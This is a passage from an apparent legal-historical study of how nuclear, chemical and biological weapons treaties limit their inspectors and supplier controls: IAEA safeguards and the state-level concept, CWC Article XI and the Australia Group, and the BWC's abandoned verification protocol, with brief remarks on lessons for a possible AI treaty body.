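For about twenty years, inspectors mostly checked what states declared. According to an IAEA account, they tacitly assumed that a state's first report was complete. In its statement for 1990, the agency reported, much as it had every year, that it had detected no diversion of safeguarded material. After the Gulf War, inspectors acting under a UN Security Council resolution found that Iraq had concealed work on several methods of enriching uranium and had separated plutonium on a laboratory scale. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021) cites an estimate that Iraq's programme, if it had stayed hidden, could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993.

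Lawyers still disagree about whether INFCIRC/153 had prevented the agency from looking beyond declared sites. Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, argues that inspectors had kept to those sites out of habit. Paragraph 2 gives the agency a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and the drafters rejected a proposal to confine inspection to the material that the state had reported. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), published on the law blog Arms Control Law, calls her argument "revisionist" and says that it arose after the Gulf War and that the United States has promoted it in the Board ever since.

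Valery Bytchkov, a safeguards specialist whom Mayhew interviewed, takes a position between the two. He thinks the general provisions in Part I of the model are broad enough to cover a whole country, but that the procedures in Part II follow an older system designed for individual plants. His seems the best account of what went wrong. The text supports Rockwood's view of what the agency was entitled to verify, and the rejected proposal counts against her critics. But the special inspection was the only explicit procedure for checking whether a declaration was complete, and before 1992 the agency had formally used it three times, always at declared locations.

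The Board ended the habit without changing the model's text. In September 1991 it asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's declared inventory was complete as well as correct. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful use was under safeguards. A year later, when North Korea's figures were inconsistent, the Board decided that access to further information and sites was "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18. It had reached some of these decisions through a chairman's summary of the discussion, and a few states later argued that such summaries do not count as formal decisions. Rockwood calls that argument disingenuous, since the Board had handled even findings of non-compliance in this way.

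### A protocol that states could refuse

In late 1993 the secretariat began a review called Programme 93+2. It divided its proposals into measures that existing agreements allowed and measures that needed new legal authority. The Board accepted the secretariat's plan for the first group in June 1995. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. States that conclude a protocol declare more about their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places. The agency had just suffered the worst failure in its history and had strong support from governments, yet its staff concluded that they could not get this access by reinterpreting existing agreements.

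That restraint meant any state could decline. The agency's members restated this in IAEA's *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2015), a resolution that calls joining the protocol each state's "sovereign decision". By September 2015, 127 states and other parties had protocols in force. The agency was then applying safeguards in about 180 states, so roughly fifty had no protocol in force.

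States that do join can get something in return. Once the agency concludes that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it can inspect the less sensitive plants less often. At a power reactor using low-enriched uranium, for example, Rockwood says visits could fall from four a year to one. This was not enough for Brazil, whose 2008 National Defence Strategy rejected any additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-armed states had made progress on their own disarmament. Brazil also had technology to protect from the wider access that the protocol would give inspectors. In 2004 it had refused to let them see its centrifuges in full at the Resende enrichment plant, citing industrial secrets, and the agency had to negotiate an arrangement that left the machines partly hidden.

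Other reluctant states objected on legal grounds, asking why the agency needed a protocol if it already had the right to check for undeclared material. Rockwood answers that the older agreements give the agency that right but few tools for using it, while the protocol provides regular and predictable access. Her answer is convincing, but it also implies that a state can limit inspectors' access by not signing the protocol.

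### The quarrel over the state-level concept

From the late 1980s the secretariat planned its inspections using written criteria, which specified how often inspectors should visit each type of plant and how thoroughly they should check it. The aim was to detect a diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, and a diversion of material that would need much more processing for use in a bomb within a year. Inspectors treated a given type of plant the same way in every country with the same type of agreement.

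The state-level concept replaced this checklist with a plan for each country. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the method. Analysts first work out every technically plausible way the country could obtain material for a bomb. A country with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor, for example, might divert uranium from the plant, secretly shape it into targets, irradiate them in the reactor, and extract the plutonium at a hidden site. The analysts then set an objective for detecting each step, rank the objectives, and choose inspections and other checks to meet them. The secretariat wanted to stop spending money on routine checks of little value. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards had grown by 14 per cent in five years, and the budget had not kept pace.

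The agency had used such plans since 2001, beginning with Australia, and had coined the name "state-level concept" in its report for 2004. Nobody challenged the concept seriously until the Board met in June 2012. That year, Russia accused the secretariat of carrying out the members' resolutions selectively and of taking decisions "behind closed doors". Rockwood found this surprising, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-armed state, does not have a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

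Mayhew, who interviewed diplomats and officials, attributes the quarrel to several causes. In 2011 the Board had found Syria in non-compliance, largely on the basis of American intelligence, and some governments disliked the agency's use of such material or had not known about it. A 2010 speech by the head of the safeguards department made an old practice sound new. Officials then made matters worse by contradicting one another in front of the Board about whether the state-level concept differed from an earlier scheme called integrated safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) adds that the IAEA had to clarify whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use everywhere. Relations between the great powers also contributed, as Washington and Moscow had by then been drifting apart over nuclear verification for about a decade (Hibbs 2020).

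Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative, gave the most careful version of the complaint in a speech in October 2014 (full text in Arms Control Law's *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, 2014). He said the old criteria left little room for politics because they based the amount of inspection on the type and quantity of nuclear material and the number and type of plants. Under the new concept, he said, the amount depended on the secretariat's judgement of each country, which might be based on information from foreign intelligence services. He accepted that the agency could use all relevant information, but he wanted it to disclose the source of any outside information and defend that information in open discussion at the Board.

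The objection is sound, though Russia had its own reasons for distrusting American intelligence. Any government can check whether the inspectors have followed a fixed formula, even if the formula is wasteful. It is harder to check a plan that the secretariat writes for one country, particularly since, as Mayhew notes, the agency does not show that country the plan.

The secretariat had tried to explain itself in an eleven-page report, IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), which met a hostile reception. It then spent much of 2014 in technical meetings with member states. The IAEA document that came out of them, more than sixty pages long, contained several assurances:

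- The concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not change how the agency interpreted existing ones (paragraphs 11 and 43).
- The agency would not use it to get from a state without an Additional Protocol the information and access that the protocol provides (footnote 11).
- Only six factors specific to a state could affect its plan, among them its type of agreement, its nuclear industry and its record of cooperation (paragraph 22).
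- Analysts would study routes to nuclear material, not the design of weapons, and would not judge a state's intentions (paragraph 63).
- Routine inspection would stay within the limits already agreed with each state (paragraph 85).

The secretariat gave up nothing by offering some of these assurances, since it had always maintained that the concept fitted the existing agreements. The list of factors was a larger concession, but it constrained the secretariat only loosely. Berdennikov objected that the document gave only examples of what each factor might include, and that a state's "cooperation" was whatever the secretariat thought it was.

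Governments then argued over how firmly to bind the agency to the assurances in its 2014 document, which the Board had only "taken note" of. Mayhew writes that at the IAEA taking note usually amounts to approval, whereas Rockwood calls the term neutral. Russia held that it implied neither approval nor disapproval, and wanted the assurances in a resolution of the General Conference, where all member states sit. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015), Russia proposed a series of new paragraphs, several copied from the secretariat's document. Brazil proposed its own list and a paragraph stressing that the agency must keep strictly to each state's agreement. Australia replied that Brazil's wording implied that the agency would otherwise exceed its rights. Russia also demanded that the secretariat present the information behind its suspicions to the Board for a decision.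 The United States resisted, saying that this demand went beyond what the Board had discussed.

The final resolution of 2014 required close consultation with each state over its plan, and the state's agreement to practical arrangements for any checks on its territory that were not already in place. The following year's IAEA resolution listed five of the secretariat's assurances and called the 2014 document "the reference point". It contained no rule on disclosing sources.

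The secretariat kept extending the method. Mayhew reports that in 2017 it wrote plans for 62 countries, 28 of which had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. By the end of 2019 it had plans for 131 states, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements. Russia and its allies had obtained promises about how the agency would use the concept, but they had not stopped the agency from applying it to more countries.

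### Which limits held

The duty not to hamper development, the part of Article III(3) that diplomats quote most, contributed little to the limits on inspectors. In the 2014 debate, Russia and Brazil based their proposed limits on the terms of the safeguards agreements and on the secretariat's assurances. Iran has since relied more on the link between safeguards and Article IV. *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), issued by Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna before the conference, argued that safeguards must not affect a state's right to a full national fuel cycle, and that proliferation concerns must not restrict that right in any way. The argument has some basis in the text, since Article III(3) requires safeguards to comply with Article IV. But paragraph 6(c) of INFCIRC/153, the agreement that puts Article III(3) into practice, directs the agency to concentrate on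 the stages that yield material readily usable in weapons, so even if a state is entitled to an enrichment plant, it should expect more inspectors there than at a reactor.

The rule on minimum information held, but it restricts only what the agency may require from a state. In 2014 the secretariat promised not to ask for more than states already owed. Since the 1990s, however, the agency has made much greater use of satellite images, trade data and reports from other governments, and Mayhew finds no legal barrier to this. The drafters worried about inspectors asking too many questions and did not foresee how much the agency could learn from other sources. An AI treaty that copied paragraph 8 would also leave the use of such sources unrestricted.

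The single stated purpose also allowed more than it seems to. Searching a country for hidden material helps prevent diversion to weapons just as well as counting fuel rods does, so the agency could greatly expand its work and still comply with paragraph 2.

The numerical caps survived, and the secretariat reaffirmed them under pressure. They are the easiest limits to enforce, since a government can count inspector-days. However, the dispute barely tested them, because the agency was short of money and the state-level concept was partly a way to do fewer routine inspections. The caps would matter more for a body that had a growing budget and wanted to use it.

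States' strongest protection was that new obligations required their consent. After Iraq, almost everyone in Vienna agreed that inspectors needed wider access, but no state had to grant it unless it accepted a new legal instrument, the Additional Protocol. The protocol remained optional even when the agency began writing plans for countries that had refused it. But the need for consent did not help governments that objected to a new method of using powers they had granted decades earlier. Arbitration was poorly suited to that complaint because it settles disputes between the agency and one state about that state's agreement.

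That left the Board and the General Conference, which have pushed both to expand inspections and to restrain them. Between 1991 and 1993, governments alarmed by Iraq and North Korea used the Board to widen what inspectors looked for. Twenty years later, governments worried about the secretariat made it explain its methods and put its assurances in writing. Member governments can restrain an inspectorate when enough of them distrust it, but after a frightening discovery they are likely to ask it to do more.

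## 1984–2026: The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group

Chemical suppliers formed the Australia Group in 1985, more than seven years before any state signed the CWC, whereas nuclear suppliers formed their group when the NPT was already in force. The CWC's negotiators therefore had to decide what should happen to the Australia Group. Many developing states thought a treaty with its own inspectors would make the group redundant. The group's members came close to agreeing in 1992, but it still exists and is now much larger.

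### A stopgap with a common list

In November 1983 Iran complained to the United Nations that Iraq was attacking its troops with chemical weapons, and in 1984 a UN team confirmed the use of mustard gas. According to McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, news reports soon followed that Iraq was making the nerve agent sarin, or soon would be, using chemicals imported from Western countries and plants built by West German firms. Iraq could buy the ingredients, known as precursors, through ordinary trade because they also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is one chemical step away from mustard gas, but manufacturers also use it in inks and dyes.

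In August 1984 Australia began to require an export licence for eight chemical weapons precursors. North American and European governments passed similar rules, but their lists differed, and some buyers were reportedly looking for ways around the controls. So Australia invited other exporting countries to compare their controls, and fifteen states met at its embassy in Brussels in June 1985. By the early 1990s the Australia Group had a common list of 54 precursors.

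McCormack, an Australian lawyer writing soon after the convention opened for signature, describes the Group as a measure to slow the spread of chemical weapons until the convention entered into force. The Australian government claimed only that the controls made weapons harder, slower and more expensive to acquire. Julian Perry Robinson, a British scholar whom McCormack cites, thought that the controls had also encouraged new suppliers in Asia and Latin America. McCormack notes, however, that the new suppliers charged more and could not supply as much as the old ones. Governments also wanted to avoid scandal. Revelations that German firms had helped Libya with a chemical weapons plant at Rabta had embarrassed the West German government.

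Developing states objected to the Group continuing alongside the convention. *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders and French, 1999) explains why this mattered so much to them. A country that has never faced a chemical threat gains little security from a ban on chemical weapons, yet it must pay for declarations and inspections. Easier access to chemicals and technology was its compensation, and for some countries perhaps the only reason to join. These states argued that the convention already had export rules for the most dangerous chemicals, so suppliers needed no further controls on exports to fellow parties. The Group's controls in principle treated parties and non-parties alike, and its list overlapped only partly with the convention's. For example, it included sodium cyanide, which gold mines use, and hydrogen fluoride, a basic industrial chemical, neither of which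 the convention lists.

The suppliers relied on Article I, which forbids a party from helping anyone, in any way, to do what the convention prohibits. The convention does not specify how a government should keep that promise, so an exporter could plausibly argue that it had to check its customers, including those in countries that had signed the treaty.

### Article XI in the last months of negotiation

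By early 1992, about a fifth of the draft under negotiation in Geneva was still in square brackets or footnotes, which marked disagreement. McCormack names Article XI among the main unresolved issues. In March, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete text that offered compromises on all the disputed issues at once, so that states could accept a loss on one article in exchange for a gain on another. Australia also chaired the suppliers' group, which Article XI threatened, and its text included a compromise on that article.

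The chairman of the negotiating committee, the German diplomat Adolf von Wagner, produced his own version in June and defended it in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). Some delegations wanted no export restrictions outside the convention once it entered into force. Others would not accept anything that endangered a state's sovereign right to control its exports. Von Wagner hoped the dispute would fade as inspections built confidence. Working from a paper by a Brazilian diplomat, he strengthened the duty not to hamper development by deleting the words "as far as possible". He also added free trade in chemicals to the preamble's aims.

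His draft barred parties from maintaining trade restrictions among themselves that were "inconsistent with the object and purpose of this Convention". Because the preamble now included free trade, he read that purpose as covering both the elimination of chemical weapons and the promotion of trade. He therefore thought that, to the extent the convention succeeded in excluding chemical weapons, other restrictions designed specifically to stop their spread would lose their legitimacy under it. Controls for unrelated purposes could continue. This was close to what the developing states wanted, but it depended on the convention's success and set no date.

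The final text replaced that test and bars only restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". Restrictions would now be judged against the parties' specific obligations, including the duty never to assist a weapons programme, rather than against a purpose that included free trade. A supplier could therefore defend its licensing system as a way of carrying out an obligation.

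In August 1992 Australia's ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, told the Conference on behalf of the Group that its members undertook to review their chemical export controls in light of the convention's implementation, aiming to remove them for parties in full compliance. This commitment, made outside the treaty, gave developing states back part of what the new wording had taken away and made the package easier for them to accept. The Conference on Disarmament (1992) sent the draft convention to the UN General Assembly in its report of 3 September, and 130 states took part in the signing ceremony the following January.

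The promise was weak because it did not legally bind the members and let them decide for themselves which parties were in full compliance. By November the British minister Douglas Hogg was describing it more cautiously. He told Parliament that the Group had undertaken to review its work "to ensure consistency" with the convention, and that Britain would seek to maintain effective controls (Hansard, 1992). Members could decide that their existing controls were consistent with the convention and keep them all.

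### What the five items of Article XI(2) require

Paragraph 2 of Article XI, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, makes all five of its items subject to the rest of the convention. A party therefore cannot use any of them to avoid its obligations under Article I.

Items (a) and (b) contain the right to use chemicals and the duty to facilitate exchange. Neither obliges anyone to sell, so anyone complaining about a refused sale has to rely on the other items.

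**Item (c)** bars national and international restrictions that are incompatible with the convention and impede trade in chemistry for industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes. It binds the parties only "among themselves", so it doesn't protect countries outside the convention.

Suppose that a mining company in one party orders sodium cyanide and the supplier's government refuses a licence. The buyer's government has to name an obligation that the refusal is incompatible with. The obvious candidates are the duties to avoid hampering development and to facilitate exchange, both in Article XI itself. The supplier's government will reply that Article I obliges it not to assist a weapons programme. It has much the stronger case if it has evidence that the company is a front for such a programme, but the complaint is a good one if it refuses every order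 from that country without looking at the buyer. Item (c) therefore works better against blanket embargoes than against case-by-case licensing, which the Group's members say they use.

Item (d) comes closer than any other provision in these treaties to forbidding the expansion of a mandate. Parties may not use the convention as "grounds for applying any measures other than those provided for ..." under it, so a government cannot cite the CWC as authority for an embargo the CWC does not provide for. Parties also may not use another international agreement to pursue an objective inconsistent with the convention.

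The first half of the rule, however, restricts only the justification for a measure. A government can comply with that half of item (d) by citing its own national security law instead of the convention. The words "or permitted" weaken the rule further, because a supplier can argue that the convention permits any restriction that item (c) does not bar. The second half covers agreements outside the convention, but the Australia Group exists to keep chemical weapons from spreading, which is consistent with a ban on them.

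Item (d) also applies to the parties rather than to the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the rule for an AI body. In June 2018 the parties voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's fact-finding mission there had only established whether attacks had taken place. Russia objected that such a power required an amendment to the convention. Article XI gave this objection little support, because naming an attacker places no burden on civilian chemistry. A peaceful-uses clause protects an activity, so it does not prevent a body from gaining powers that leave that activity unaffected.

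**Item (e)** obliges parties to review their existing rules on chemical trade and make them consistent with the convention's "object and purpose". Negotiators dropped this broader test from item (c) in the summer of 1992. Developing states can use it to argue that the review should take free trade into account. But each party reviews its own rules, with no deadline and no outside examiner.

### Separating weapons from ordinary chemistry

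The convention's limits on its inspectors are much more exact than anything in Article XI. They work because the drafters separated the question of which chemicals a state may not use as weapons from the question of which factories the inspectors should visit.

Article II of the convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as one unless its owner intends it for a purpose that the convention does not prohibit, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Because the ban needs no list, it covers toxic chemicals that have not been invented yet, as well as common ones such as chlorine, which is on none of the convention's lists. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but an army that fills a bomb with it has made a chemical weapon. The convention lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare, a distinction that delegates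 agreed on only near the end of the negotiations.

A ban this broad would give inspectors reason to visit almost any chemical factory. The detailed rules, in the Verification Annex, prevent that by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and a fourth category for other organic chemicals. The amounts in the table are annual.

| Category | Examples | Declaration required above | Routine inspection above | Cap on routine inspections |
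|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close precursors, with little civilian use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g for research, medicine or drugs; any amount made for protective purposes | Every declared facility | No fixed number |
| Schedule 2: significant risk, some civilian use | BZ (an incapacitating agent), thiodiglycol | 1 kg of BZ; 100 kg of other toxic chemicals; 1 tonne of precursors | 10 kg of BZ; 1 tonne; 10 tonnes | Two a year per site |
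| Schedule 3: large civilian use | Phosgene, chloropicrin | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Two a year per site |
| Other organic chemicals | Ingredients of many drugs, pesticides and plastics | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | Two a year per site |

A party may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The Schedule 2 rules cover plants that make, process or consume the chemicals, but the Schedule 3 rules cover only producers, so most firms that buy a common Schedule 3 chemical such as phosphorus trichloride have nothing to declare. The annex also exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives from its rules on unscheduled organic chemicals.

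That last category caused the most trouble. Von Wagner recalls three rival positions: "deep and narrow", "broad and shallow", and nothing at all beyond Schedule 3. He chose a broad duty to declare with light inspections, focused on plants working with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that many chemical weapons contain. He postponed these inspections until the convention's fourth year so that the parties could first learn from experience. Companies declare a whole site, but inspectors concentrate on the relevant plant within it. According to von Wagner, even the difference between "plant" and "plant site" became an intractable political problem.

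Besides the cap for each site, the annex sets one for each country that covers Schedule 3 and the last category together. Each year, a party may receive at most three inspections plus a number equal to 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive eight inspections a year, and any country with 340 or more can receive 20. Inspectors would need at least fifty years to see every site in a country with 1,000. The cap benefits large chemical producers most, and it means that routine visits to ordinary factories can deter cheating only modestly.

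These caps do not apply to challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a place where it suspects another of cheating. During the negotiations, delegations proposed giving the accused state from a few hours to six months to prepare. Some also wanted quotas on challenges, but others feared that quotas would make an exceptional measure look routine, and von Wagner left them out. Instead, the convention lets the OPCW's Executive Council, on which some of the parties sit, stop an inspection within 12 hours of a request. This takes a three-quarters vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. The rule favours inspection, because the accused state needs the large majority. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years, so nobody knows how the Council would use this power.

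The schedules can grow, but slowly. Amending the convention itself takes a special conference, where any single party can block the change by voting against it. The drafters wanted a quicker process for the schedules. A change that the Executive Council recommends takes effect if no party objects within 90 days, and if one does, the full Conference of the parties decides. A new listing can therefore bind a party that opposed it, whereas under the IAEA's model agreement a state can refuse to accept newly listed nuclear materials. The parties made their first additions only in November 2019, when they added the Novichok family of nerve agents and some related chemicals to Schedule 1 after an attack with a Novichok in Britain the year before. The convention's purpose-based ban already covered those agents, which removed much of the pressure to keep expanding the schedules.

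### The Group after the convention

The Australia Group (1994) reaffirmed the statement of August 1992 but argued that its controls already satisfied the convention. It said export licensing fulfilled Article I and was consistent with Article XI because it was "focussed solely" on preventing assistance to banned activities. If that argument is correct, a review would not need to remove any controls. The Australia Group (1996) expected the convention to enter into force around April 1997 and scheduled its next meeting for October 1997.

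The US Senate then made the Group's survival a condition of American ratification. Opponents of the treaty had warned that Article XI would force the United States to weaken its export controls. In April 1997, days before the convention entered into force, the Senate gave its consent with 28 conditions. Under the seventh, the collapse of the Group or a substantial weakening of its controls would be a fundamental change of circumstances affecting the convention's object and purpose. The president also had to certify that every member of the Group had assured the United States, at the highest diplomatic level, that the Group's measures were fully compatible with Article XI(2) and that the member would maintain them against non-members.

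This is very hard to reconcile with the same governments' 1992 promise to review the controls with the aim of lifting them for parties that complied with the treaty. They now promised to keep the controls on every country outside the Group, including compliant parties. Developing states had accepted the treaty text with the 1992 promise on the record, but they had no legal means of enforcing that promise.

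The suppliers have a serious defence, because joining the convention has not proved that a state complies with it. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction. Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues report in *The export control regimes* that in 2017 an OPCW mission confirmed the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun. The Australia Group (2026) welcomed an OPCW report, dated 24 May 2026, of a significant find in Syria of munitions, chemicals and equipment that the former government had never declared. Von Wagner had expected restrictions to lose their legitimacy as the convention succeeded, and in Syria it plainly did not succeed. Syria's record justifies careful checks on exports to it and to similar states, but it is a poor reason for keeping controls on a party with a clean record, which is the case the 1992 statement addressed.

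Meanwhile the Group widened its scope several times, adding biological weapons, then manufacturing equipment and the related technology and software (Brockmann, *The Australia Group at 40*, 2025). In June 2002 it adopted new guidelines that were also meant to keep chemical and biological weapons from terrorist groups (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Australia Group Adopts New CBW Export Control Guidelines*, 2002). None of these steps needed the consent of importing states. The convention's own lists barely changed in the same period, because changes to them must go through a body that includes importing states.

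The Australia Group's guidelines commit members, in accordance with Article XI of the Convention, not to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons or terrorism. Read literally, this protects very little trade, because almost any dual-use chemical could contribute. In practice, the protection depends on how each government judges licence applications.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, strengthened the suppliers' legal position by requiring every state to have effective export controls. Many governments that introduced these controls copied the Group's lists. Brockmann credits the resolution with making such controls more widely accepted. A country that applies the Group's list to its own exporters is also in a weaker position to call the list illegitimate.

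Critics continued the argument inside the OPCW. In 2003 the parties had adopted action plans on national laws to carry out the convention and on universal membership. Iran, Cuba and other non-aligned states wanted a similar plan for Article XI that would cover export restrictions as well as aid. Western governments did not want the organisation to supervise their licensing decisions. In December 2011 the Conference of the States Parties adopted a decision called *Components of an Agreed Framework for the Full Implementation of Article XI*. It dealt mostly with training, laboratory capacity, chemical safety and contacts between scientists. The decision gave developing states a firmer basis for the OPCW's assistance programmes, but no timetable for lifting export controls.

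Zanders and French warned in 1999 that states which joined for economic reasons might lose interest if the benefits did not arrive. Disappointment over Article XI seems to have kept few countries away, since the convention now has 193 parties. The main holdouts are Egypt, which has never signed, and Israel, which has never ratified. For both, the regional military balance matters far more than access to chemicals.

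The Group has grown from 15 founding states to 42, plus the European Union, and it admits new members only by consensus. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro have declared that they follow its guidelines without being members.

India's admission on 19 January 2018 was the most striking, because India had long criticized supplier groups. Bauer and colleagues trace the change to India's 2005 civil nuclear deal with the United States, after which it sought to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group and later all four of the main export control groups. China could not block India's admission to the Australia Group because it is not a member. Indian commentators welcomed admission as a diplomatic success that might help India join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it has still not done. India adopted the Australia Group's controls instead of getting them lifted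 under Article XI, and in return gained a vote on their future content. It still does not always vote with the suppliers. When China brought three resolutions on peaceful uses to the UN General Assembly between 2021 and 2024, most of the Australia Group's members voted against them, and India abstained each time.

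## 1991–2026: The Biological Weapons Convention's missing protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. Its parties have tried twice to agree on some form of verification, first in a negotiation that collapsed in 2001 and then in a working group whose last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Both times they also argued at length over Article X, the convention's peaceful-uses clause.

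### A clause copied from the NPT

Poland put language on peaceful cooperation into a 1970 draft treaty that covered both chemical and biological weapons. In 1971, Bulgaria and other Soviet-bloc states included it in their draft of a separate treaty on biological weapons. Most of the wording came from Article IV of the NPT, which had entered into force the year before. Brazil and other non-aligned states then proposed amendments, including a duty to cooperate in developing and applying biological discoveries.

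Hardly anyone objected to Article X. Revill and Garzón Maceda (2022), in *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention*, write that it received limited attention in the negotiations, whereas diplomats had fought over the nuclear version for more than a year. The stakes probably looked lower because in 1971 nobody had yet spliced genes from one organism into another, and governments did not guard biology as they guarded uranium enrichment.

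The BWC has no inspectors, so its duty not to hamper peaceful biology falls only on governments, whose actions under the convention affect foreign laboratories mainly through export controls. Article III forbids parties to transfer biological weapons to anyone or to help anyone make them. Brockmann notes that the Australia Group, which extended its controls to biological weapons in 1991, cites that article as a basis for its guidelines. With no international institution to restrain, the peaceful-uses clause therefore became grounds for objecting to other states' export licensing.

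The peaceful-uses clause also became a basis for claiming assistance. From the second review conference in 1986 onwards, the parties called in their final documents for more training, disease surveillance and vaccine production in developing countries. In 2006, 2011 and 2016, they urged states with advanced biotechnology to take "positive measures" to promote technology transfer.

In the first paragraph of Article X, parties undertake to facilitate exchange, and those able to help "shall" cooperate. That is hard to reconcile with the critics' view that the article was meant only to stop the convention from getting in the way of legitimate work. Developing states shifted the emphasis from the second paragraph, which covers that purpose, to the first, but both are in the treaty. The main weakness of their claim is that the article doesn't specify how much help is required, so a government that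 runs one training course a year can say it complies even when a government still waiting for a vaccine plant accuses all the others of failing to.

The review conferences did not settle the argument over exports either, since importers and exporters can each quote the same final document. The conferences repeatedly stated that parties should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. From 2006 they also called for effective national export controls, so that goods go abroad only for permitted uses.

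### Seven years on a protocol

In 1991 the parties asked government experts to study whether verification was feasible. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, open to every party, which began negotiating a protocol the next year. Cooperation under Article X was one of the four main topics in its mandate.

The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft full of square brackets around disputed wording. Delegates gradually came to agree on which areas of technology exchange the protocol should cover, including training, disease surveillance, research capacity, vaccines and work with bodies such as the World Health Organization, but not on who would supervise the exchange. The non-aligned states wanted a Cooperation Committee to monitor and review what each party did under Article X. Opponents objected most to proposals to let the committee prescribe new measures or assess parties'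 compliance. With those powers, an organisation created to expose biological weapons programmes could have found a country without one in breach for giving too little aid.

Transfer controls caused more disagreement. In 1994 China and several other states called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between parties. Their argument, also made in the CWC talks, was that inspections would make suppliers' own checks redundant. Others wanted to bring export controls under the convention, or to create a body that would hear complaints about refused licences. Exporting states replied that Article III made each government responsible for its own transfers, so governments could not leave licensing decisions to a committee.

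The exporters had the stronger case on whether to lift controls. A biological weapons programme can be small and look very like vaccine research, so a clean inspection report would have been weaker evidence that a buyer was not making weapons than it is in the chemical field. The exporters' case against hearing complaints about refused orders was weaker. A buyer who does not know why a supplier refused an order cannot correct a mistake or improve its security. Suppliers would still have made the final decision under a procedure that required them to give reasons.

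When the parties met for their review conference in November 2001, they still disagreed strongly over export controls. Rissanen (2001), in *Calm After the Storm*, reports that Iran called the Australia Group's restrictions "unilateral, discriminatory and self-imposed" and warned that keeping them after a protocol took effect would damage the convention's universality. India wanted transfer guidelines that all parties had negotiated and accepted. Brazil feared that the informal supplier groups might violate Article X. Pakistan objected to states that invoked Article III to justify applying the convention selectively. Canada, an Australia Group member, accepted that Articles III and X needed balancing but insisted on strong national controls and coordination among suppliers.

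In the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced the bracketed draft with a compromise text of his own. It included provisions on technical cooperation and left export licensing to national governments. China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya and Pakistan resisted using it as the basis for the final phase of talks. In late July the United States announced that it would take no further part, and the negotiation stopped. That November, South Africa still hoped to salvage the provisions on technical cooperation.

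American officials later gave three main reasons. They thought a traditional inspection system would not work for biological weapons, that it would expose defence and commercial secrets, and that states seeking weapons would use the protocol to undermine export controls. Only the third reason concerned Article X, and it is the least convincing. Australia, which chairs the Australia Group and had its own export controls to protect, told the November conference that an instrument such as the protocol would have been "the best way of reinforcing the Convention". Japan and the European Union still wanted to strengthen the treaty through multilateral agreement. If the text had endangered the Group's controls as badly as American officials feared, the other members would have had good reason to say so.

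The peaceful-uses clause was therefore not to blame for the collapse, because the United States would have objected to inspections even if Article X had never existed. Nobody can know whether the six states that resisted the chairman's text would eventually have accepted it, or how much of their resistance concerned exports. In the general debate that November, they appeared to be among the keenest to resume negotiations. Two days after the debate ended, the US delegation reportedly announced that it would not support continuing the group in any form, so nobody could test the six states' willingness. Cuba complained, with some justice, that Washington had pressed for weaker clauses and then cited the text's weakness as a reason to reject it.

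The episode has shaped the convention's politics ever since. China, Iran and Russia lead a small group of states that mainly blame the American decision of July 2001 for the treaty's weakness, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*.

### What parties do under Article X

With no protocol, each party decides for itself what Article X requires. To make the results visible, the 2011 review conference set up a database where governments could offer or request help, and encouraged them to report on their cooperation every two years.

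By 2024, only twelve states and the European Union had submitted reports, though the convention has well over 180 parties. There were 39 reports in all, including those from the Global Partnership, a group of governments that funds work against weapons of mass destruction. The database held 76 requests and only 30 offers, and the two did not match well. Requests were mostly for equipment, technology and public health capacity, while offers were more often for help with drafting laws and carrying out the treaty.

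Between June 2024 and January 2025, researchers held 35 interviews with 48 people close to the convention, from 26 countries, to ask why so little came of these arrangements. Of these people, 29 worked on or with national delegations, nine came from international organisations and ten were independent experts. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme. Thirteen delegations declined to take part, and the researchers did not treat the sample as representative of the parties.

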